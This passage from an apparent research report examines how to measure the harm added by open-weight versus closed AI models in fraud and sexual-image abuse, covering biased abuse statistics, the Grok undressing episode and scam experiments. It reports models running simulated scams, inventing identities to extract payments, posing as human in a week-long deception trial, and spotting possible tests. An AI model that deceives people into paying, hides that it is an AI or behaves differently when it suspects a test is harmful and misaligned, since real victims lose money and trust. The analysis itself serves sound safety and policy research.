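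The researchers found the 34 interviewees through charities, survivors' networks and existing contacts, so the sample was not random and several may have worked for the same syndicate. Some may also say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot. Open-weight models have improved since the interviews. The finding also applies only to text. The compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short video calls, and a preference for ChatGPT doesn't show which models that software uses.

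### How an even split can look lopsided

Developers of closed models publicly report some of the abuse they find. According to SentinelLABS, this includes criminal groups using the models for spam, phishing, propaganda and break-ins. These reports confirm that fraudsters use closed models, but not how many do. According to The Record's summary, OpenAI's June 2025 report dealt with misuse by governments. Hughes and colleagues note that the companies generally keep the underlying data private.

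No company can produce an equivalent report for a model that people run themselves. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, according to Sundriyal and colleagues, but victims can rarely tell which model the scammer used.

Suppose that 1,000 scam operations use language models, half of them closed and half open-weight. If developers detect and report 18% of the closed-model operations, and police raids and hosting companies expose 2% of the open-weight ones, there will be 90 published cases involving closed models and 10 involving open-weight models. Someone counting only those cases would conclude that scammers prefer closed models by nine to one, even though equal numbers of operations use each.

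The general rule is:

reported closed cases ÷ reported open cases = (true closed cases ÷ true open cases) × (chance that a closed case comes to light ÷ chance that an open case does)

The same 90 reports to 10 could therefore come from very different realities, depending on the last ratio.

| How many times likelier a closed case is to come to light | True closed share | True open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
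| Equally likely | 90% | 10% |
| 3 times | 75% | 25% |
| 9 times | 50% | 50% |
| 36 times | 20% | 80% |

Nobody has measured that ratio for scams. It could well be large for operations that run models on their own machines and smaller for those that rent an open-weight model from a host that keeps logs.

Some sources are biased the other way. A scan for Ollama servers finds mostly open-weight models because Ollama is built to run them, and sellers who pass off a commercial model as their own make the market look less dependent on the big developers than it is. Adding up developers' reports, server scans and advertisements would not cancel these biases.

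Buying the chatbots, reading the forums and interviewing workers are better methods for this question because each could have revealed either kind of model. Each method has flaws, but all three revealed heavy use of closed models, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a result of who was monitoring use. Scammers use open-weight models too, as FreedomGPT and probably the Mixtral chatbot show. The evidence doesn't establish a ratio of closed to open-weight use, but it suggests that many offenders choose closed models because these models write well, need no special hardware and seldom refuse the innocent-looking requests that a scam requires.

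Open-weight models could still add to the harm by being cheap. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automating the conversations, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an API. Those conversations occupied 87% of the staff in one division the researchers mapped. If a capable open-weight model cost less to run than a worker costs to guard and feed, it could remove that obstacle, even if it refused the same requests as ChatGPT.

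## Abuse reports before and after releases, bans and shutdowns

Researchers can check whether reports of harm rose after a model's release or fell after a ban. Unlike tracing which model an offender used, a good before-and-after study could estimate the harm that would not have happened without the model. But it needs a count that measures the same thing before and after the event, and the available counts often change for reasons unrelated to offenders.

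### Four counts

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives tips about child sexual abuse from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of tips that involve AI. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) searches for abuse images and works to get them taken down. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* covers 2025. For fraud, the main American sources are the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency.

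| Source | One unit | Figure for 2025 | How AI enters the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | A tip, with any number of files attached | 1.5 million tips | The sender ticks a "Generative AI" box |
| IWF | An image that breaks British law | 4,586 images | Staff judge that AI made the image |
| FBI | A complaint | 22,364 complaints, $893 million lost | The complaint refers to AI |
| FTC | A report of an imposter scam | $3.5 billion lost | The total covers scams with and without AI |

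None of these figures shows which model the offender used. They could still reveal the effect of a release if the total jumped soon after the release and nothing else explained the jump.

### What moved the hotline figures

NCMEC recorded 4,700 tips involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 22-fold rise in 2025 came from Amazon, which submitted 1.1 million tips while scanning the data it used to train its models.

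Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to the single AI checkbox on the reporting form. A company may tick it for an AI-generated image, a typed prompt, or an existing photograph of abuse found in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 tips in the first half of 2025. For six months, newspapers and senators cited them as evidence of a surge in synthetic images, but Amazon later stated that none of the tips concerned AI-generated material. Its software had matched files against a list of known abuse images. Many of the matches were wrong because Amazon had deliberately set the scanner to flag too much, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

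Without Amazon, the 2025 total is about 400,000 tips, the figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), and the rise is sixfold. But Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 tips in 2024. If it ticked the box on all of them, tips from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000, so the size of the increase depends heavily on how Amazon filled in the form.

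Many of the remaining 400,000 tips don't concern a new image. NCMEC counts at least 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, 30,000 about users who tried to generate it by uploading a file with written instructions, and 145,000 about users who engaged with or altered an existing abuse file using AI. Another 133,000 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell what role AI played.

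Most tips of this kind can come only from a company that runs an AI service and monitors what people upload to it. OpenAI filed 75,000 of the 485,000 AI-related tips in the first half of 2025. Together, OpenAI and Amazon filed 94%. An image made at home with an open-weight model leads to a tip only if it later reaches a company that looks for abuse material. The count would rise if OpenAI improved its monitoring, and might fall if offenders left OpenAI for open-weight models.

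New legal duties can also change the number of reports. Since 2024 the REPORT Act has required American companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records increases of 158% in enticement reports and 323% in sex trafficking reports, and attributes them partly to the law. The total for AI-related reports includes some exploitation through chat, so the law may have raised that too.

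A count by one team with fixed criteria avoids some of these problems. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies flagged only about 11,000, even though the form had let them do so since October 2023. The IWF's figures are also counts by a single team. It recorded 4,586 AI images in 2025, about 1% of all the illegal images it recorded that year. In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The number of illegal AI videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports.

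These increases are too large to dismiss, but they don't measure how much material offenders made. The IWF's 17 analysts search for material themselves as well as responding to reports, so the total depends partly on where they look. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that in 2023, one month of material from a single dark-web forum gave the IWF over 20,000 explicit pictures that it suspected were made with AI. The total also depends on counting rules. Under the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, changing one pixel makes a file count as a new image. An offender who generates 50 variants of a scene can therefore add 50 to the total, while a grid of many small pictures adds only one.

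Better models can raise or lower the IWF's count. British law treats an AI image like a photograph only if it is realistic enough to pass for one, and staff record cruder images separately. As models improve, more of their output meets that standard, so the count can rise even if offenders make no more images. Analysts also used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked. They may now record some AI images as ordinary photographs, which would lower the count.

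### What moved the fraud figures

The FBI did not record an AI label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can compare its 2025 AI figures with the years before modern voice cloning and chatbots.

The label is also imprecise. A victim who put money into a bogus "AI trading" fund would count even if scammers had written every message themselves. Someone who never suspected that a voice was synthetic would be missed. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and the FBI thinks many victims of such scams don't realise AI was involved. It puts reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. That is a small sum for the crime people most associate with voice cloning, but some victims may be too embarrassed to report it.

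The FTC's longer series shows reported losses to imposters nearly tripling since 2020. It combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including other agencies and companies, so the total can grow when a new source joins. Most fraud also goes unreported. *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, in the Spokesman-Review, cites the agency's estimate that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, more than twelve times the reported losses for 2025. If 8% of losses are reported to the FTC and a publicity campaign raises that to 9%, the reported total grows by an eighth without any extra fraud. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that agencies' data are too limited to establish the total number of scams or the total losses.

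### Estimating an effect from a series

Suppose a hotline receives 70, 80, 90 and 100 reports in four successive quarters. A developer then releases a model, and in the next quarter the hotline receives 180. Reports have risen by 80, but they were already increasing by 10 a quarter. If that trend had continued without the release, the hotline would have received 110 reports, so the estimated effect of the release is 70 additional reports.

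This method is called an interrupted time series. With more data, a researcher would fit an equation to the whole series:

reports = starting level + trend × time + jump × after + change in trend × time since the event × after

"After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The jump is the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether the effect grows or fades. The researcher has to assume that the old trend would have continued, that nothing else changed the number of reports at the same time, and that the hotline kept counting in the same way. NCMEC's figures for 2025 badly violate the last assumption, so a study that used them to estimate the effect of a model released early that year would mostly have measured Amazon's scans.

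A comparison series can help to remove other influences. Suppose that reports of a similar abuse, which the new model could not have affected, rose from 100 to 150 over the same period. Publicity or a new reporting rule might explain that increase, and would probably have raised the first series as well. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(180 − 100) − (150 − 100) = 30

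The release now appears to have added 30 reports, not 70 or 80. This estimate is better only if the two series would have changed by the same amount without the release, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can't verify this assumption directly, but they can check whether the series moved together in earlier years.

They also have to decide whether "moved together" means changing by the same number of reports or by the same percentage. If the comparison series had risen from 200 to 300, it would have gained 100 reports, or 50%. Adding 100 to the first series gives an expected 200 reports and an effect of −20. Adding 50% gives an expected 150 and an effect of 30. They could therefore conclude from the same data that a release reduced harm or increased it, and only knowledge of how the reports arise can justify the choice.

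### A release that reaches everyone

When a developer publishes weights, people all over the world can download them on the same day, so no country can serve as an unaffected comparison group. A researcher could instead compare countries where many people own powerful graphics cards with countries where few do, but people without such a card can still use a nudification website that runs the model elsewhere. Richer countries, where more people own these cards, also differ in many other ways, including how readily victims report abuse.

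In the earlier example, suppose the release also caused 20 of the extra reports in the comparison series. Without the release, both series would have reached only 130. The release then added 50 reports to the first series, but the calculation still gives 30. If the release added the same number of reports to both series, the estimate would be zero however much harm it did.

A national law allows a better comparison because it applies to only some people. Britain, for example, has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse images. The IWF's total would be a poor measure of the law's effect because it covers material from around the world. NCMEC sorts its tips by country, so a researcher could compare British tips with those from similar countries, although 14% of all tips in 2025 had no known origin. Such a study would estimate the effect of banning specialised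 models while general ones remain available, not the effect of releasing the general ones.

A closed service is easier to study because its developer can launch it in one country before another, or block a feature only in some places. But the developers, who could do the most to make such comparisons possible, also have the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

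The closest thing to a direct test of openness came in 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 behind a closed API in April and Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Both models could make realistic pictures from a written description. Researchers later got some nudity past DALL-E 2's filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, online communities had formed to make such images with it.

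OpenAI's and Stability AI's models differed in training data and safeguards as well as openness. OpenAI had removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI had left pornography in its training data and supplied a filter that users could easily switch off. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the later abuse to the combination of sexual training data, open weights and weak safeguards, and don't try to separate the effects of the three.

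Two later models supply the missing combinations.

| | Strict limits on sexual content | Weak limits on sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | DALL-E 2 | Grok's image editor |
| Open-weight | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Stable Diffusion 1.x |

The table suggests that limits on sexual content matter a great deal whether or not a model is open. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.x both had filtered training data, and hobbyists made far fewer sexual versions of Stable Diffusion 2.x than of its predecessor. Grok's editor was closed, yet people misused it on a huge scale. The table can't show how much openness adds, even if we compare only the models within each column, because Grok's editor appeared more than three years after DALL-E 2, the models had very different numbers of users, and the kinds of evidence available for each differ.

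There is also no good series of abuse reports that spans the release of Stable Diffusion. NCMEC began to count AI-related tips in January 2023, five months after the release, and the IWF began to monitor AI material in early 2023, so neither has a baseline from before it. Kamachee and colleagues cite a report from the security company ActiveFence that the number of online threads about making sexual deepfakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Thread counts measure interest in making these images rather than how many were made, and the increase was published without a comparison series.

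Even with monthly data, the effect of a release is hard to detect if it builds up gradually. Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning an image model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs, followed in September, and easy interfaces came later. Misuse had at first focused on celebrities, and these tools extended it to anyone with a few pictures online. The tools are arguably part of the release's effect, because hobbyists could adapt the model only once they had its weights. A study that looked for a sudden jump in August would therefore miss much of that effect.

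Ó Ciardha and colleagues, citing Europol, say the open image models of 2021–22 brought a marked step change in misuse. The order of events and the tools offenders used support that judgement, but they don't show how much harm would have been avoided if Stability AI had kept its model closed.

### Two events in May 2025

Bans and closures should be easier to study than releases because they affect particular sites or files on a known date. MrDeepFakes, which called itself the largest deepfake community, closed on 4 May 2025. In the same month, Civitai banned models that depict real people. Anyone who finds a drop in sexual deepfakes that summer will therefore struggle to tell which event caused it.

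People who lose one site can move to another. In February 2018, Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and Ding and colleagues report that many of those subscribers moved to MrDeepFakes. A study of Reddit alone would have found that the ban removed nearly all the activity. To measure the effect of closing MrDeepFakes, researchers would have to follow several sites and private channels from well before it closed in May 2025. Cui and colleagues have detailed data on one likely destination, 4chan, but their threads date from January to March 2026, so they can't show whether activity there rose when MrDeepFakes closed.

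The Civitai ban allows a neater design because, before May 2025, some famous women had a LoRA on the site and others did not. Researchers could compare the number of new sexual deepfakes of each group before and after the ban. A general change in the popularity of deepfakes should affect both groups, so a larger fall among the women who had a LoRA would suggest that the ban worked.

This comparison could overstate the ban's benefit if offenders switched to different victims. Suppose the ban leads people to make 100 fewer images of women in the first group and 100 more of women in the second. The total is unchanged, but the estimate would be −100 − 100 = −200, which looks like a large benefit. Researchers would therefore also need to check the total. The ban was also a weak experiment because users quickly reposted thousands of the deleted files elsewhere online.

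A study of these two events could show how much it matters that deepfake tools and communities are easy to find, which is useful for deciding how hosting sites should behave. Because neither event withdrew the underlying image models, the study wouldn't show what would have happened if the weights had never been published. Ding and colleagues call for research into the "ripple effects" of different interventions.

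### Grok

The clearest recent episode involved a closed model. On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X became able to edit real photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. Many used it to make images showing women undressed or in bikinis, which Grok posted on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI to estimate how many were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group judged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, to be sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The group also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, equivalent to about 23,000 in total.

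If the sample was random, the larger figure has a margin of error of about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its margin is proportionally wider, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could easily cause larger errors in both estimates than sampling does.

A second count gave a broadly similar result. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million in 11 days, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, or about 180,000 a day.

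However, Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so 3 million is not a count of NCII. "Sexualised" also covers much milder images than those on 4chan, where Cui and colleagues found about 590 items a day. Grok's daily total was more than 400 times as high, mainly because of a different definition and a much larger audience, so the comparison does not show that closed models do 400 times as much harm.

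X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers on 14 January. It also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature where such edits were illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people afterward. Both counts end by 9 January, so they can't show how far the number of images fell.

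The people who made these images did not have Grok's weights, so the company could have blocked their requests from the start, but it chose to offer the feature. For a release decision, the harm expected from a closed model therefore depends on which safeguards its developer will actually run and whether they will survive commercial pressure. Once the outcry began, X was able to restrict every user of the feature within about two weeks, which the developer of an open-weight image editor could not have done.

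The restrictions also affected some users and not others, which allows comparisons that a worldwide release of weights does not. On 9 January free users lost the feature while paying users kept it. With X's records, a researcher could compare what the two groups made before and after that date, accounting for free users who then paid to regain access. Researchers could also compare countries with and without blocks, although some users could get round the blocks with a VPN. Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could do part of this work without the company's help.

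Tips to NCMEC would be a less reliable guide. In 2025, more than half of xAI's tips did not include enough information to show where the offence occurred. NCMEC reports that the tips improved markedly in early 2026. The number of xAI cases that NCMEC could refer to local police might therefore have risen as the restrictions took effect, even if users were making fewer abusive images.

A fall in Grok's output would not mean an equal fall in harm, because some users may have switched to another tool. The easiest one to reach was xAI's own app, but some may have turned to nudification sites or asked strangers on 4chan. An increase in 4chan requests after 14 January would have been good evidence of substitution, but Cui and colleagues' collection of threads begins on 27 January, so it cannot show whether there was one.

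## Experiments with simulated scams and human participants

Experiments can provide a comparison that real releases seldom allow, because the researcher decides who gets which model. Some scam experiments use software to play the victim, which lets researchers test many models cheaply but reveals little about how people would respond. Other researchers have tested AI-written messages on human volunteers. No published trial of this kind seems to compare a closed model with an open-weight one stripped of its safeguards, although that comparison would come closest to measuring the harm that openness adds.

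### An automated romance scam

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, asked whether an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions through other software) could run a romance scam more cheaply than a person. They built an artificial dating site, social network and email service, and filled them with invented profiles. A run succeeded if the agent emailed a target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details. They tested each of 19 models ten times. Agents succeeded in 21 of the 190 runs, all with open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026).

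The overall rate of 11% isn't much use for judging risk, because a scammer would pick a model that works. No model could succeed more than ten times, so at least three models must have succeeded, and some of them may have done so nearly every time. Francis and colleagues found that very small models weren't capable enough but moderately sized open ones were.

The closed models' zero successes are also less conclusive than they look. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, since a model with that rate would still fail all ten runs about 5% of the time (0.74^10). If eight closed models all had the same success rate, 80 failures would put that rate below 4%. But their rates probably differ, and a scammer needs only one model that works.

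Nobody in the experiment tried to get around a refusal. A real scammer might reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts, so the results best describe someone who gives up at the first refusal. The researchers also didn't adapt their prompts to particular models, so some of the open models that failed might have succeeded with better instructions.

The choice of endpoint also matters. Asking for a bank transfer most plainly reveals a fraud, so a safeguarded model is especially likely to refuse that step. But scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff handle the money stage. A syndicate could therefore use a closed model for weeks of friendly conversation and leave the final request to a person. EconoTimes reports that the closed models generally stopped at an earlier stage. Knowing exactly where they stopped would show whether their safeguards could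 disrupt this division of labour.

The successful runs cost about $0.20 each in model use, and Francis and colleagues put the saving over human labour at more than 90%. These figures bear on an obstacle that insiders had described a year or two earlier, that trafficked workers were cheaper than an API. However, the researchers had programmed the profiles to comply, so the agents never had to spend weeks winning trust. Longer conversations cost more, and the cost rises faster than the number of messages if the model rereads the whole history before each reply.

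The saving is also more plausible for the conversations than for a whole operation. In Gressel and colleagues' division of staff, 87% handled the conversations. Replacing them with free software would cut staff costs by 87% if everyone earned the same, and by less if managers earn more than trafficked workers.

### A delivery fee for free furniture

One fraud common on Facebook Marketplace takes only a few messages. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers anything. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, instructed ten models to play this seller. Squire told them to collect $70, or $35 upfront and $35 on delivery, and to discourage the buyer from picking up the furniture, but never used the word "scam" in the instructions.

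Each model played both seller and buyer in 30 conversations for each of four kinds of buyer. The most trusting buyer needed only an account to pay into, while the "guarded" one wanted some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again. The buyer paid something in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

Squire includes open and closed models but doesn't label each one. The table sorts them by who ran them. OpenAI and xAI ran their own models, and Amazon's cloud service ran Anthropic's two Claude models. Independent hosting companies ran the other six, which indicates that their weights are open.

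| Model | Paid, out of 120 | Share | Paid by the guarded buyer, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 87% | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 85% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 83% | 19 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 77% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89 | 74% | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 48% | 0 |
| **All open-weight** | **544 of 720** | **76%** | **50 of 180** |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 75% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 65% | 0 |
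| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 21% | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All closed** | **193 of 480** | **40%** | **0 of 120** |

These shares differ from some of Squire's own, which leave out conversations where the model refused to sell or broke off to warn the buyer. Muse scores 89% when those conversations are excluded. Counting all 120 conversations is better for comparing harm, because a refusal also protects the buyer.

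The open-weight group collected payment almost twice as often as the closed group, but Grok and Opus account for most of the gap. Without Grok, the closed group's rate would be 54%, and without Grok and Opus it would be 70%. GPT was slightly more successful at fraud than Qwen and much more successful than Muse. A study of other closed models might have found hardly any difference between the groups.

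The sample size for comparing the two groups is ten, the number of models, rather than 1,200, the number of conversations. Of the 210 ways to pick four of the ten models, only seven give a group that ranks at least as low as the closed one. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but Squire didn't choose the models at random, so it may not hold for other models.

Results varied within each group, which shows how much depends on the developer. Grok refused in all 120 conversations, but less than a year earlier another xAI product, Grok's image editor, had produced millions of sexualised pictures. A developer that is strict about one kind of misuse is evidently not always strict about another. Among the open-weight models, Muse warned the buyer and stopped selling in 55 conversations. Meta was able to train this behaviour into a model whose weights it released, though a scammer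 could try to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning.

The two groups differed more sharply with the guarded buyer. Closed models collected no payments in 120 conversations, while open-weight models collected 50 in 180. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM obtained these payments by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. GPT and the two Claude models usually agreed to take the money on delivery instead.

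Each model also played its own victim, so GPT may have failed with the guarded buyer partly because it made a warier buyer than Kimi did. Squire suggests using one fixed model as the buyer in future, which would remove this problem. Some models, mostly Opus and Kimi, also wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, in several cases because of a payment address at example.com. Opus might therefore be less careful with a real scammer whose details looked authentic.

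In 133 conversations, the buyer paid even though the seller's reasoning or messages had described the arrangement as a possible scam. Ninety of those involved the two Claude models. Their reasoning tended to focus on whether the seller was being honest, and sometimes concluded that it was, rather than on what the buyer could lose.

The open-weight models had no practical cost advantage in this fraud. Four of them cost less than half a cent in computing per payment and GPT cost about five cents, but even five cents is under 0.2% of a $35 payment. The gap in ability between open and closed models didn't matter much either. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, collected only one payment fewer than GPT.

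### Advice for a human fraudster

Squire and Francis et al. used open-weight models as their developers had released them. Researchers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested some with weakened or missing safeguards. They assessed how much models would help a person commit fraud, and judged that 88.5% of responses offered little the person could act on. Only 5–7% seemed ready to use or contained specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from the open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

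This is direct evidence that removing safeguards changes what a fraudster can get from a model. The low overall percentage doesn't contradict Squire's 61%, because the tasks were different. Unlike chatting to a buyer about patio furniture, asking for a plan to commit fraud gives the model an obvious reason to refuse and requires knowledge that a web search wouldn't reveal. The benefit of an unrestricted model probably varies just as much between stages of a single scam.

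### Trials with people

Simulated buyers can't show whether a real person would pay. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their software used two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to look up each person online and write an email based on what it found.

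| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group on average, the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is less certain, because groups of that size could easily be too small to reveal a difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The generic emails contained no personal details, so the trial doesn't separate the effects of AI and personalisation.

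*Can AI Models Be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reported that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The two trials sent different emails to different people, so the drop from 54% to 11% mostly shows how much response rates depend on the set-up, and neither trial can serve as the other's comparison group.

Gressel and colleagues ran a longer trial, which tested trust-building. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. To make the agent pass for human, the researchers added typing delays, small errors and messages split into bursts. A single instruction not to reveal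 that it was an AI overrode the models' safeguards against posing as a person.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (four people) for the human. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

The apparently large difference in compliance comes from few people. Everyone dealt with both partners, so a statistical test has to be based on those who complied with only one of them. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and 0.18 if none of them did. The apps also differed. The human promoted a puzzle game and the AI promoted a productivity tool, which some people may have preferred. Real scammers have more practice than the human partners had, although the human partners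 were not handling dozens of victims at once.

The trial shows that a closed model, with its safeguards in place, could keep up a deceptive friendship for a week. Gressel and colleagues didn't test an open-weight model, which could have added little at this stage unless it was cheaper or more persuasive. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

### What a randomised trial looks like

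The best example of how to measure uplift comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

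Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69% of people with it succeeded compared with 55% of those without, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.6.

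Several features of the study by Hong and colleagues would suit a study of scams. They published their main measure before they began, so they couldn't pick a flattering one afterwards. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers also recorded how far each person got and found the AI group ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which a count of finished tasks alone would have missed.

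The trial's main weakness was its small size. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result therefore rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models but not a moderate one. A small pilot with genuine novices might have given a better estimate of the baseline.

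Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI rather than open models with closed ones, but they turned off the filters that normally screen requests about biology. Their AI group therefore had roughly what an open-weight model of the same ability would offer, except that the models may still have refused some requests because of their training. A third group with the filters on would have shown how much harm the filters prevent.

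### Three groups for a scam trial

A trial of fraud could include that third group. The researchers would recruit people to play the scammer, whom we can call senders, and other volunteers to receive their messages. They would assign each sender at random to one of three arms:

1. The internet and ordinary software, but no generative AI.
2. A closed model with its usual safeguards, which senders may try to get round.
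3. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

Suppose recipients respond to 10% of the messages in the first arm, 16% in the second and 20% in the third. AI would then have raised the response rate by ten percentage points, but only four of those points would come from using the unrestricted open model instead of the closed one.

The four points would still mix openness with ability, because the closed model might write better. To separate the two, the researchers could host the same open-weight model twice, once as a mock closed service with refusals, filters and account bans, and once with none of these. Any difference would then come from the safeguards. This design isolates the effect of openness better, but using a commercial model is closer to the choice that scammers face. A well-funded trial could include both.

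The trial could also provide the evidence on substitution that tracing studies lack. When the closed service refuses a request or bans an account, the researchers could let the sender look for another tool, then record what happens. Some people would find an open model within minutes, others would write the message themselves, and others would give up. Paid volunteers may persist longer than a half-interested teenager, or give up sooner than someone whose income depends on fraud, so the researchers would have to vary the reward and see how much the results change.

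### How many people it would take

The number of recipients depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two arms with response rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

recipients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20% and 10%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per arm.

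| Response rates to tell apart | Recipients per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 20% and 16% | 1,440 |
| 12% and 10% | 3,840 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

In the invented example, 200 people per arm would be enough to show that the open model is more effective than no AI, but showing that it is more effective than the closed model would take seven times as many. A trial of ordinary size could therefore easily find that AI makes fraud more effective but find "no significant difference" between open and closed models. Such a trial would be too small to measure the effect of openness reliably, so its result would not be evidence that openness has no effect.

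These figures assume that every response is independent. If one sender writes to 20 people, their responses will tend to be alike, because a talented sender does well with most of them. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of recipients per sender and ρ measures how alike their responses are. With 20 recipients per sender and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each arm needs about 390 recipients instead of 200, divided among about 20 senders.

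Trials of several thousand people are feasible when the task is short. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total, but many large studies of persuasion take only a few minutes of each person's time. A month-long simulated romance with 1,440 people in each arm would be harder to run, and researchers might do better to test its stages separately.

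### Consent and the choice of participants

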